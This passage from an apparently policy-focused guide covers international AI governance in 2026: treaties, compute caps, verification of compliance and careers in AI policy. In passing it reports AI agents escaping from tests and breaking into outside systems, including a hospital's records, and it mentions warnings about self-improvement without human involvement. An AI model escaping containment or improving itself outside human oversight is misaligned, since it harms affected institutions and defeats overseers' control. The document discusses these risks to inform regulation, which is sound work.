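Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among anonymous policy specialists, who noted that the organisation had no Western signatories, few African ones and no clear commitments, and called it more of an exercise in optics. But governments put capacity-building first in the UN's consultation, so an organisation that delivered computing power and training could attract many more members. Nothing in the plan so far would require a Chinese developer to test a model or report an incident. The specialists also worried that this body and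 the American-led Pax Silica group would divide AI governance into two camps.

### When soft law became hard

*Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal article by a former OECD chief of staff, criticises all these forums for producing only words. It appeared after the Security Council discussed AI in September 2026. As a precedent, it cites the 15% minimum tax on large companies that the OECD brokered in 2021. That effort unravelled when President Trump withdrew the United States in 2025, and an AI agreement without legal force could fail in the same way.

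The record on AI is better than that criticism suggests. The OECD's definition of AI entered the agreed text of the EU's AI Act within weeks. Companies' promise at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks became part of the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025 and a legal duty in California under SB 53 in January 2026, 20 months after the summit. Participants in a discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues said that SB 53 also draws on the International AI Safety Report. The participants made a similar claim about Chinese AI law, though China's warnings about loss of control are mostly in non-binding documents.

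Lawmakers might have acted without the Seoul summit. Three leading developers already had frameworks before it, so California and the EU may have copied those more than the summit pledge. The summit probably contributed by spreading frameworks to companies that had none, so that legislators could then mandate them without being accused of requiring something infeasible.

Faults in soft law can also carry over into later texts. The Seoul text let each company choose its own threshold for intolerable risk, and the EU's Code still does. Once companies have built their procedures around such a gap, they will resist closing it.

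Voluntary rules can work without becoming law if somebody checks them. The Financial Action Task Force, which governments set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, issues recommendations that are not a treaty, but it reviews each country and publishes a list of those that fall short. Banks then become wary of doing business there. Nobody has built an equivalent for the Seoul commitments. An official body could review each company and publish the results, and governments could tie public contracts to them, without a new treaty.

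The definition of an AI incident may be the next to move from soft law into statutes. Since 2024, the OECD has used "incident" for events that lead to harm and "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm. If British and Australian officials copy only the definition of "incident" into their reporting rules, the rules will not cover an agent that escapes from a test and does no damage.

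## How a binding international agreement on frontier AI would be negotiated and checked

A company that breaks the Seoul commitments loses only some reputation. Governments that want to hold one another to a rule need a treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has produced the first binding treaty on AI. Work on it began in 2019, and it had still not taken effect in late October 2026.

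### The steps of a treaty

| Step | What happens | The Council of Europe's AI convention |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments agree what to negotiate and who will do it | One committee studied the idea from September 2019, and a second began negotiating in 2022 |
| Text | Negotiators write and adopt the treaty | First public draft in June 2022, adoption in May 2024 |
| Signature | Governments declare that they intend to join | Since 5 September 2024 |
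| Ratification | A government formally agrees to be bound, usually after a vote in parliament | The EU, on 15 May 2026 |
| Entry into force | Enough parties have ratified | Needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members |
| Domestic law | Each party makes its own laws match | The EU relies on the AI Act |

In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified the convention, which needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. The convention would then take effect three to four months after the last of these. If the fifth ratification arrived on 15 January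 2027, for example, it would take effect on 1 May.

Ratifying a treaty is a separate political decision from signing it, and ratification can fail long after the signing. The European Parliament consented to the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence by 455 votes to 101, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The United States signed the convention under President Biden but has not ratified it.

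Outsiders had the most influence before the negotiations began, when the first committee consulted more than 200 participants in 2021. Once governments were bargaining over the text, they moved the difficult points into a closed drafting group. The committee published four drafts, but the governments' positions are still secret (Stoyanova 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Campaigners could therefore comment on the drafts but could not find out which governments they needed to persuade.

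### What the convention requires

The convention requires each government that joins to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). These include documentation and, "where appropriate", tests before a system's first use. People whose rights an AI system has violated must be able to complain to an authority. Each government also needs an independent oversight body, and must report on its progress within two years of joining.

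The text contains no computing threshold, list of dangerous capabilities or fines. Parties settle disputes by negotiation, and any of them can leave with about three months' notice. Stoyanova argues that such general wording does not necessarily weaken the duties, because courts can interpret them together with existing human rights law. Such interpretation may help someone who loses a benefit because of a faulty algorithm, but it is much less useful to an official deciding whether a developer may release a model.

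The convention's research exclusion is relevant to the break-ins of summer 2026. It covers research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which a model broke into a hospital's records would probably meet that condition, so this exclusion is easier to overcome than the AI Act's. Where appropriate, the parties must also exchange information about serious risks that arise in research.

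### How negotiators weakened it

The first drafts applied to both public and private actors and gave individuals specific rights, such as a right to have a person review an automated decision. Both features were gone from the July 2023 draft.

Negotiators argued until the end about whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States had no vote, because it is only an observer at the Council of Europe, but it could refuse to sign. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the talks reached a stalemate in January 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom were threatening to stay out if the treaty covered private companies. They wanted each country to choose whether to include its own. The European Commission insisted on covering companies, as the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council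 of Europe always had.

Under the compromise, a government must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. It must "address" the risks from other companies, and it declares how it will do so. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary ones. The EU said it would rely on the AI Act, so its ratification gave developers no new duties.

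The exemption for national security is even wider. The convention excludes national defence completely, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still respect international law, but the convention assigns nobody to check that they do. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption. The convention could exempt an intelligence agency's use of a frontier model for hacking while covering a tax office's use of the same model.

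According to Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, the European Commission and many EU governments preferred to give way and accept a weaker treaty with more signatories, since the AI Act would bind companies in Europe anyway. American officials did not want to act before Congress had decided how to regulate AI. Hoxtell expects the exemptions to limit the convention's effect.

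The negotiators gave up direct coverage of companies and have so far gained too little in return, because the United States has signed the convention but not ratified it. Still, a general treaty can be a base for stricter ones. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, and a protocol on frontier models could bind only the countries that joined it. Amending the convention itself would be harder, because every party has to accept the change.

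### What a frontier agreement could contain

The simplest provision is a red line, such as "No party shall let an AI system control the launch of nuclear weapons." That wording is fairly clear, but a ban on developing "uncontrollable AI" would be unclear because developers disagree about what makes a system controllable and can seldom prove beforehand that a system is controllable.

Reporting is easier to agree on. Each government could promise to tell the others within, say, 72 hours when a model escapes from a test or attacks a foreign system. Independent inspection would go further, because outsiders would check what a developer had reported. An agreement could also limit how much computing power a training run may use.

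The newest proposals concern AI systems that improve themselves. In the letter Prime Minister Burnham read to MPs, AISI warned that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. It said this had brought *recursive self-improvement* without human involvement much closer in recent months, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. AISI also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

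A ban on AI self-improvement is hard to draft because AI already writes much of the code at frontier companies, and nobody proposes to stop programmers from using it. One option is to require a named person to approve each large training run and each change to the safeguards of the next model. Inspectors could check that the approvals were given, but they could not easily tell whether the person had understood the thousands of lines of code that an AI wrote for the run.

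### Two draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development by limiting the computing power anyone may use for training. The draft borrows from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. It leaves much of the enforcement to an international agency that the parties would still have to negotiate.

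The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic, published a much stricter draft two years later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban parties from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, or trying to. MIRI wants the United States and China to lead the coalition. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would be illegal. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep the chips in a supervised facility.

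The limit of 16 chips seems absurdly low until one works out how long they would need to break the cap. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40% of that, then

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

A small laboratory could therefore keep its chips without being able to train a forbidden model in a useful amount of time. The estimate assumes that training methods stay the same. If their efficiency tripled every year, then after two years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts some AI research. Such restrictions are far more intrusive than counting chips and would be very hard to enforce in universities.

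The two drafts also differ in how they would treat countries that stay out. Article I of MIRI's draft obliges parties to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent superintelligence in non-party states. MIRI argues that the usual promise not to help others is too weak, since a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Article I does not define "reasonable". Trade sanctions would qualify, but a government might also claim that sabotaging a foreign data centre does. People who doubt that superintelligence is close, or that it would be so dangerous, will worry more about this clause than about the risk it addresses.

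### What inspectors could check

Governments are more willing to accept limits if they can tell whether their rivals are keeping them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made this point in a 2025 study, which treats being able to verify compliance as a condition for reaching an agreement. The main verification methods are at very different stages of development.

| Method | What it would detect | What it would miss | How ready it is |
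|---|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres, checked by satellite and power records | Large undeclared sites | Small sites, and what any site is computing | Usable now |
| Chip accounting | Chips missing from a declared stock | Chips that nobody ever declared | Needs a register, but little new technology |
| Inspection of training records | False claims about a declared run | Runs that nobody declared | Researchers have tried it on small models |
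| Checks built into or attached to chips | Forbidden uses of a monitored chip | Unmonitored chips, and some disguised training | Needs years of development and testing |
| Interviews and protected whistleblowers | Secret projects, including ones that use little computing | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Usable now where the law protects them |

**Power.** A frontier training run uses a conspicuous amount of electricity. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds), with chips like those above that each draw 1.4 kilowatts, including their share of the servers and cooling:

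10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

32,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 45 megawatts

A training run on about 32,000 chips draws about 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of American homes. It needs a large grid connection and cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit MIRI proposes, needs only about 320 chips and 0.45 megawatts, an ordinary load for a factory. A stricter cap prevents more of the dangerous training but is much harder to check from outside.

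**Chip accounting.** Inspectors don't have to count every chip. If a country declares 100,000 and has secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere, a random check of 300 serial numbers would find at least one missing with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The missing 1,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about a month, but would need almost eight years for 10²⁶. So this check is fast enough to enforce a high cap, but a low cap would require inspections every few weeks. The check also depends on an honest starting figure, because chips smuggled in before the first declaration would never appear in the sample.

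**Training records.** During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. It could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each one, which would reveal any later change. The inspectors would then choose a few intervals between checkpoints at random, rerun the training for each and compare the results. Rerunning 10 intervals out of 1,000 takes about 1% of the original computing. If the developer had falsified a fifth of the intervals, the inspectors would have an 89% chance of noticing (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but they would miss a single false interval 99% of the time. The results never match exactly, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so inspectors also need to agree how much difference to allow.

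The records become more useful when inspectors compare them with the hardware's capacity. The 32,000 chips above can perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If the owner can account for only three-quarters of that, the missing 10²⁶ operations could have been used for another frontier run that the owner didn't disclose.

**Checks on the chips.** A chip could record what it computes, or an attached device could monitor the traffic between chips. The simplest check is on a chip's location, which American law may soon require. A more ambitious proposal would limit the connections between groups of chips, because training one large model normally needs a lot of communication between groups, while answering users' questions needs little. But in *reinforcement learning*, a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which can be hard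 for a monitor to distinguish from answering users' questions.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that governments could eventually combine six largely independent layers of verification, three based on technology in or attached to AI chips and three based on people. They cautioned that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. Inspectors could also steal secrets, so a developer would want them to use equipment that neither side could tamper with.

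None of these methods works well against a small team that discovers a much better training method on a few hundred chips. Protected whistleblowers may therefore be more useful than satellites for detecting violations of a ban on self-improving AI. But whistleblowers are least likely to come forward in the countries where other governments would most want them to.

### The politics of autumn 2026

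In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the attack was an accident or an act of the US government, and a call from Washington could stop them from retaliating. Neither the channel nor the dialogue lets one country inspect the other's laboratories or limits what those laboratories may train.

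Arms control during the Cold War took decades. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, signed their first limits on nuclear missiles in 1972 and accepted inspections on each other's soil only in 1987. AI is developing too fast for a similar timetable. Governments could start by agreeing on a definition of an AI incident and a deadline for reporting one, which would not require them to reveal how their best models work.

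A wider agreement faces opposition from President Trump, who has rejected global regulation of AI. He has also dismissed warnings about its risks as a "hoax", according to Eastern Eye's *Burnham eyes UK leadership on AI ahead of first Trump meeting*. Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker" between the United States, China and everyone else. In September he told the UN General Assembly that he would use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a single set of global principles and standards, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*.

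On 30 November he gave this plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and four aims, which 10 Downing Street calls guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

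The second and third could become real duties, because a treaty can specify who reports what and whom a company must let in. The first is the most important, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee the result it describes, and the fourth is too vague to check.

AISI promised to publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami, which was still to come in early December and where Britain takes over the presidency. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico report, Burnham is expected to avoid a substantial move there and begin private talks instead. Few people know what form the compact would take. G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, and Burnham has admitted that the world cannot wait that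 long to act.

His model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed on principles that each country then put into practice (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026)). The comparison is only partly encouraging, because in 2008 every large economy was losing money and the US government wanted help. The US now has the most advanced AI developers and does not accept that AI is an emergency. The G20 also works by consensus and cannot pass laws, so the compact will probably begin as soft law. AISI's draft standards are the best opportunity to shape it, since other governments will probably start from that text.

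### An agreement without the United States

One person familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the country needed something like a "coalition of the willing". Another said that success would be a huge victory for *middle powers*, influential countries other than the United States and China. Such a coalition might include the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. Its members could require any company that sells to them to submit the same incident reports and undergo the same inspections, and they could share the results.

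The main argument against an agreement without the United States is that it would leave out most of the companies it was meant to control. Members could keep an uninspected American model out of their markets but could not stop its developer from training it or losing control of it. A limit on training would mostly restrict the members themselves, and their researchers might move to the United States. The US government could respond by imposing tariffs or withholding models. Politicians who have signed a treaty may also believe, wrongly, that they have dealt with the problem.

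Supporters can answer that treaties often gain members over time. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty took effect in 1970 without China or France, which both joined in 1992. A coalition could also test inspection methods in its own data centres, so that working equipment and trained inspectors are ready if an accident changes opinion in Washington. Waiting for every important country to join can delay a treaty indefinitely. The treaty banning nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it and some, including the United States and China, never have.

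The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks, though, because the two leading nuclear powers of 1970 were both in the treaty from the start. A cap on training without the United States would be like a nuclear treaty without either of them, and seems hardly worth the effort. Reporting and inspection, by contrast, are useful even if the US government signs nothing. For example, an incident report from an American company still helps a British hospital defend itself.

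Negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI convention weakened the rules for everyone to keep the United States, which then did not ratify. A coalition could instead adopt the stronger text, let the United States join later, and require few enough ratifications for entry into force that no single government can delay it for the rest. Members can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally from the day they sign it, which would avoid some of the years-long delay in bringing the AI convention into force.

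## When a technical background matters, and how to choose a venue

Negotiators writing an inspection clause for a treaty need someone who knows what inspectors can measure and someone who can make the duty binding. Few people can do both. Most AI policy work is similarly divided between technical and non-technical tasks. Sorting the work by task is more useful than sorting it by job title, because a policy officer may have to judge a test report, while a technology specialist may spend the day on correspondence.

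### Which tasks need which skills

| Task | What it takes | A typical error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing an evaluation | Building or testing models | The tester makes one attempt and misses an ability that appears once in 20 |
| Setting a threshold | Building or testing models | A company changes one specification and escapes the rule |
| Reading a developer's safety report | Building or testing models | An official reads "failed ten times" as "cannot do it" |
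| Drafting a test clause for a standard | Building or testing models | The clause asks for "adequate testing", which every company can claim |
| Framing an information request | Testing models, and law | A vague question gets a one-word answer, or the wrong legal form gets none |
| Briefing a minister | Technical literacy | The minister takes computing power for a direct measure of danger |
| Comparing companies' safety frameworks | Technical literacy | Two "high risk" tiers look alike but describe different abilities |
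| Proposing an amendment | Procedure | A good text arrives after the committee's deadline |
| Commenting on a Chinese draft rule | Language | The author objects to a mistranslation |
| Winning a small government's vote | Relationships | The campaigner lobbies Brussels while the ministry at home decides |

Designing an evaluation is the clearest case for someone who has tested models. Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of server in 5% of its attempts. A single attempt misses this ability 95% of the time. If the tester makes 50 independent attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is

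1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

An attacker can make 50 attempts, so a tester has to make as many. The tester must also read what the model did, because a failure may come from a broken tool rather than the model. The AI Security Institute has released Transect, open-source software that helps testers follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

Similar arithmetic applies to a developer's safety report. A model that succeeds at a task a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.75¹⁰). An official with testing experience would ask how many attempts the developer made and which tools the model had.

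Thresholds fail when their drafters don't foresee how a company will respond. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chips above a certain performance level. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Technical governance* recounts that within months Nvidia was selling China a chip of the same design with one specification changed to fall below the limit. A chip engineer could have told the drafters which specification was easiest to change.

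Standards have the same problem. A clause could require "at least 50 attempts per task, with the tools an attacker would have, and a count of the successes". A company would find this harder to evade than "adequate testing", but whoever writes the clause has to know which tasks cost too much to repeat 50 times.

Writing an information request takes both testing experience and legal knowledge. If the AI Office had asked Anthropic in June 2026 whether it isolated its hacking tests from the internet, the company would probably have said yes, because it had not yet discovered that they weren't all isolated. A tester would instead ask for a list of every test in which the model could reach an outside address, and ask how the company had checked.

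A lawyer then has to choose the form of the request, because companies need not answer some kinds of request, however good the engineer's questions are. For AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, a company need not answer a "simple" request, according to Mondaq, although it can be fined for a misleading answer.

Technical literacy is enough for most briefings and consultation replies. *Techies Wanted*, an essay for scientists and engineers considering policy work, describes an influential policymaker who did not know how cheap *fine-tuning* is. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, for example to remove its safeguards, and it takes a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training. After learning this, the policymaker apparently came to favour restricting the release of some open models. The anecdote is second-hand and anonymous, but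 if it is accurate, someone who had never trained a frontier model could have had the same effect with a short explanation.

Engineers make the opposite error. An engineer who had studied the Hugging Face break-in might send the AI Office a complaint that describes the attack accurately but assumes the AI Act covers it. If the complaint didn't address the Act's exemption for testing before release, the office would have an easy reason to set it aside.

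### Who does the work now

In August 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. So although AISI is best known for its tests, nearly two-thirds of its staff did non-technical work, such as policy, operations and strategy. AISI now reports more than 100 technical staff but doesn't give a total. It has £66 million a year, and in October 2026 the British government promised it a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

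The AI Office initially aimed to have 140 staff by the end of 2025, including 60 who already worked at the Commission, according to *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024). It passed 140 in 2026, but many of its staff promote AI in areas such as robotics and health. Counts of the AI safety unit's staff range from 36, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), to the "over 40" that the Commission reported to Parliament.

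The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had a total of 71 people in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 more posts for 2027, if the budget allows. It is unclear whether these include the 38 people the EU announced when enforcement began. If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted them to have at least 200. The Swiss-founded think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, as Christoph reports.

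The office also took a long time to fill its senior posts. Its safety unit had no head for about 18 months, until Matthieu Delescluse's appointment, reported in December 2025 (Bertuzzi 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up* reports that the Commission first looked for an adviser among its own staff and those of other EU institutions, and found no one suitable. Applications closed in December 2024, but Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, took the post only around the time enforcement began in August 2026.

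Transformer gives several reasons for the slow hiring. Recently advertised salaries were $55,000 to $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars. Recruitment took several months, and some candidates took other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. AISI can pay more than ordinary civil service rates and hires people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025.

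AISI has constraints too. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes rigid promotion rules in the British government. It adds that security clearance rules can bar experts from classified discussions if they have not lived in the UK for long.

Expert panels select mainly for reputation and independence. The European Commission chose the 60 members of its scientific panel for experience in fields such as frontier AI, technical auditing and societal impact. It also set up an Advisory Forum with members from academia, civil society and industry, and considered gender and geographical balance when choosing them. The UN General Assembly appoints the members of the UN's scientific panel, which accepted about 1.5% of candidates.

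Less is known about the people who write standards. Corporate Europe Observatory and the European standards committee JTC 21 disagree even about how many of the committee's members come from industry, and outsiders cannot tell how many of its experts have ever tested a frontier model.

### Whether technical staff are the bottleneck

In the AI Office's first months, the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* argued that the office needed frontier experience at every level, including among its policy officers. 80,000 Hours says that people with quantitative backgrounds are "badly undersupplied" in policy, but also that many roles need less technical expertise than people assume, and that employers in Washington often value a bachelor's degree in computer science. Its examples are mostly American, and it gives no figures for vacancies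 or applicants.

Both claims can be true because they concern different tasks. Few people can evaluate a frontier model independently, and a generalist who has taken a course cannot replace them. Briefings and consultation replies need people who know some computer science and are willing to learn how a ministry works, and they are also in short supply. 80,000 Hours calls this being a "bridge". It recommends a six-day, full-time governance course from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, which may teach a student enough to ask a model tester good questions.

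The AI Office's record suggests that its hiring rules are a large part of the problem. More European machine-learning graduates would help little if they took other jobs during the months that recruitment takes. Some important posts also go to people who aren't researchers, such as Matthieu Delescluse, the head of the safety unit, who has two decades of experience in digital policy. The Commission may have wanted a manager who knew the institutions, or it may have been unable to attract a researcher.

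The two institutions' early output also reflects their different tasks. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that AISI had evaluated 16 models by March 2025 and the AI Office none. In the same period the AI Office was organising the drafting of the Code of Practice, which required procedural skill more than testing expertise. A shortage of testers will limit the AI Office most when it first evaluates a model itself. Hiring more engineers would not settle the legal question of whether the Act covers an escaped model.

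### Ways in

| Route | Main requirements | Time and limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU contract post | EU citizenship, two EU languages, a selection test | One year, extendable to six |
| Permanent EU official | EU citizenship and success in an open competition | Selection can take more than a year |
| British civil service, including AISI | For most posts, British, Irish or Commonwealth citizenship and the right to work; wider for many technical posts at AISI | Some work needs security clearance |
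| Secondment to the Commission | Usually a public employer in a member state that keeps paying the salary | Up to two years at first |
| Fellowship | Varies; often a writing sample and an interview | Usually months to a year |
| National standards body | Relevant expertise and a place on the mirror committee | About half a day a week, and in some countries a fee |
| Expert panel | A strong research record and independence from developers | Two-year terms on the EU panel |
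| Think tank | Published analysis and the right to work in the country | Often depends on short-term grants |
| Written evidence | None | A day or two |

The contract posts at the Commission's AI Office are open to lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals as well as technology specialists, a category that includes social scientists and forecasters alongside engineers. A legal officer needs a master's degree in law and two years of relevant experience, or a bachelor's degree and three years. A paralegal needs a post-secondary diploma and two years. The paralegal's tasks include tracking deadlines and organising evidence, which matter when a missed step could give a company grounds for appeal.

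Applicants had to send a form by 8 September 2026 and register in the EU's database for contract staff. When a post opens, the Commission searches the forms for the best matches and may invite them to a test or an interview. Passing the test does not guarantee an offer. Anyone who missed the deadline has to watch for the next call, but can register in the database in the meantime.

Fellowships suit engineers who want to try policy before giving up a technical career, and 80,000 Hours ranks them among the best ways into government. Written evidence can lead to other routes. According to the 80,000 Hours guide, one widely read analysis of a specific technical issue can establish its author as a credible voice, even without a long CV. Unpaid routes still take time. In April 2026 civil society groups complained about delays in setting up the Advisory Forum, and Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge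 the delay and limited transparency* explains that organisations with uncertain funding need predictable dates to plan their staff's time.

### A procedure for choosing a venue

Five questions help to compare venues:

- **Access (A).** Do the person's nationality, languages and skills allow them to take part? Score 1 if the way is open, ½ if there is a serious obstacle or they can only comment from outside, and 0 if the rules exclude them or they have nothing useful to add.
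- **Reach (R).** Does the result affect frontier developers? Score 3 if it binds them now, 2 if it may soon bind them or they often act on it voluntarily, 1 if a government would first have to adopt it, and 0 if it doesn't reach them.
- **Decision (D).** Is a decision due within two years? Score 3 for one expected within a year, 2 for the second year, 1 for a process without a date, and 0 if nothing is planned.
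- **Few others (N).** How few people are doing this work? Score from 0 for a crowded field to 3 for an almost empty one.
- **US reversal (S).** How much would remain if Washington withheld models, threatened tariffs or left the talks? Score from 0 for nothing to 3 for nearly everything.

The total is

A × R × (D + N + S)

The access and reach scores are multiplied by the others because a high score elsewhere cannot make up for a zero on either. For example, a British lawyer cannot take a contract post at the AI Office, however important its next decision is. The other three scores are added together because they can partly make up for one another.

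The scores below are judgements as of December 2026, and another person could reasonably change several of them.

| Task | R | D | N | S | R × (D + N + S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement at the AI Office | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 21 |
| Testing models at AISI | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| British rules on AI agents | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| International standard on red teaming | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| UN text for May 2027 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
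| Indian law on incident reports | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The AI Office gets the highest score for reach because it can fine developers. It also gets the highest score for its decision date because it may open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic within weeks. AISI scores 1 for withstanding a US reversal, since a request from the White House was apparently enough to interrupt its access in September. The standard scores 3 on that criterion because the American standards body has one vote like any other. India's current guidelines rely on existing law, so a law on incident reports would have to start at the agenda stage.

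### Three invented people

The first person is a Portuguese machine-learning engineer who has trained language models for four years and speaks Portuguese and English. She missed the AI Office's September deadline. The second is a lawyer with only British nationality who has worked on financial regulation. The third is a policy analyst in New Delhi who knows officials in the Indian foreign ministry and has no right to work in Europe. For each person, the total for the task is multiplied by their access score.

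| Task | Engineer | Lawyer | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement at the AI Office | ½ × 21 = 10.5 | 0 × 21 = 0 | 0 × 21 = 0 |
| Testing models at AISI | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0 × 10 = 0 | 0 × 10 = 0 |
| British rules on AI agents | ½ × 10 = 5 | 1 × 10 = 10 | ½ × 10 = 5 |
| International standard on red teaming | 1 × 7 = 7 | ½ × 7 = 3.5 | ½ × 7 = 3.5 |
| UN text for May 2027 | ½ × 6 = 3 | ½ × 6 = 3 | 1 × 6 = 6 |
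| Indian law on incident reports | 0 × 5 = 0 | 0 × 5 = 0 | 1 × 5 = 5 |

The engineer's top two options are nearly tied. If she thinks AISI's access to models has become more secure since October, she can raise its score for a US reversal from 1 to 2. AISI then scores 2 × (3 + 1 + 2) = 12 and ranks first. If she had sent the Commission's form in time, her access to the AI Office would have been 1 and its score 21, far above the other options. She can apply to AISI now and wait for the Commission's next call. She could also work on the standard alongside either job.

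The British rules are well ahead for the lawyer, but that depends on whom they cover. If the regulations place duties only on the victims of an incident, their reach falls from 2 to 0, which brings their total score to 0. The standard would then come first with 3.5, but it is a poor substitute for someone without testing experience. So she should ask the department which companies it intends to cover before she spends months on the details. If ministers are undecided, that question is the best subject for her reply to the consultation.

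The analyst should probably start with the UN text, because the foreign ministry can propose wording before the May meeting. If she expects the Indian government to decide on incident reporting within two years, the decision score for an Indian law rises from 0 to 2 and its total from 5 to 7, which puts it ahead of the UN text at 6. She could draft a definition of an incident that works for both the UN text and an Indian law, so that she would lose little by choosing the wrong one.

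Small differences in these totals mean nothing. The method leaves out personal factors such as pay, family and tolerance for meetings, as well as what a job leads to later. A year at the AI Office, for example, might make the engineer a much better independent evaluator, even if she never works on an important case. The scores are most useful for finding the one or two judgements that decide the ranking, which the person can then check with somebody who works at the venue.

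### Telling after a year whether the work made a difference

The lawyer has to start this comparison before she starts the work. She could write down the change she wants, such as a requirement that developers report when an agent reaches a live system but does no damage, and how likely she thinks it is without her help. If she already thinks it is 80% likely, she should choose another change, because she would learn little about her own influence even if it happened.

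After a year she can compare her wording with the government's text. An unusual phrase or example that appears in both is fairly good evidence that her reply had an influence, especially if no other published reply contains it. If twenty organisations asked for the same thing, her reply may still have helped, but she can't claim credit for the result. She can also ask the officials what changed their minds. They may just be polite, so a specific answer, such as a case they had not considered, is better evidence than thanks. The numbers of meetings, downloads and press mentions mostly measure effort.

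The results of other work can be checked in other ways. ISO and IEC committees record what they decided about each comment from a national body, so the engineer can count how many of her technical comments the working group accepted and see whether any changed a requirement. At AISI, she could keep a confidential list of the faults she found that the developer had missed, and note which ones it fixed before launch. At the AI Office, she could check whether an evaluation revealed anything the company's own report left out. The analyst can look for her definition in the UN text and find out which delegation proposed it.

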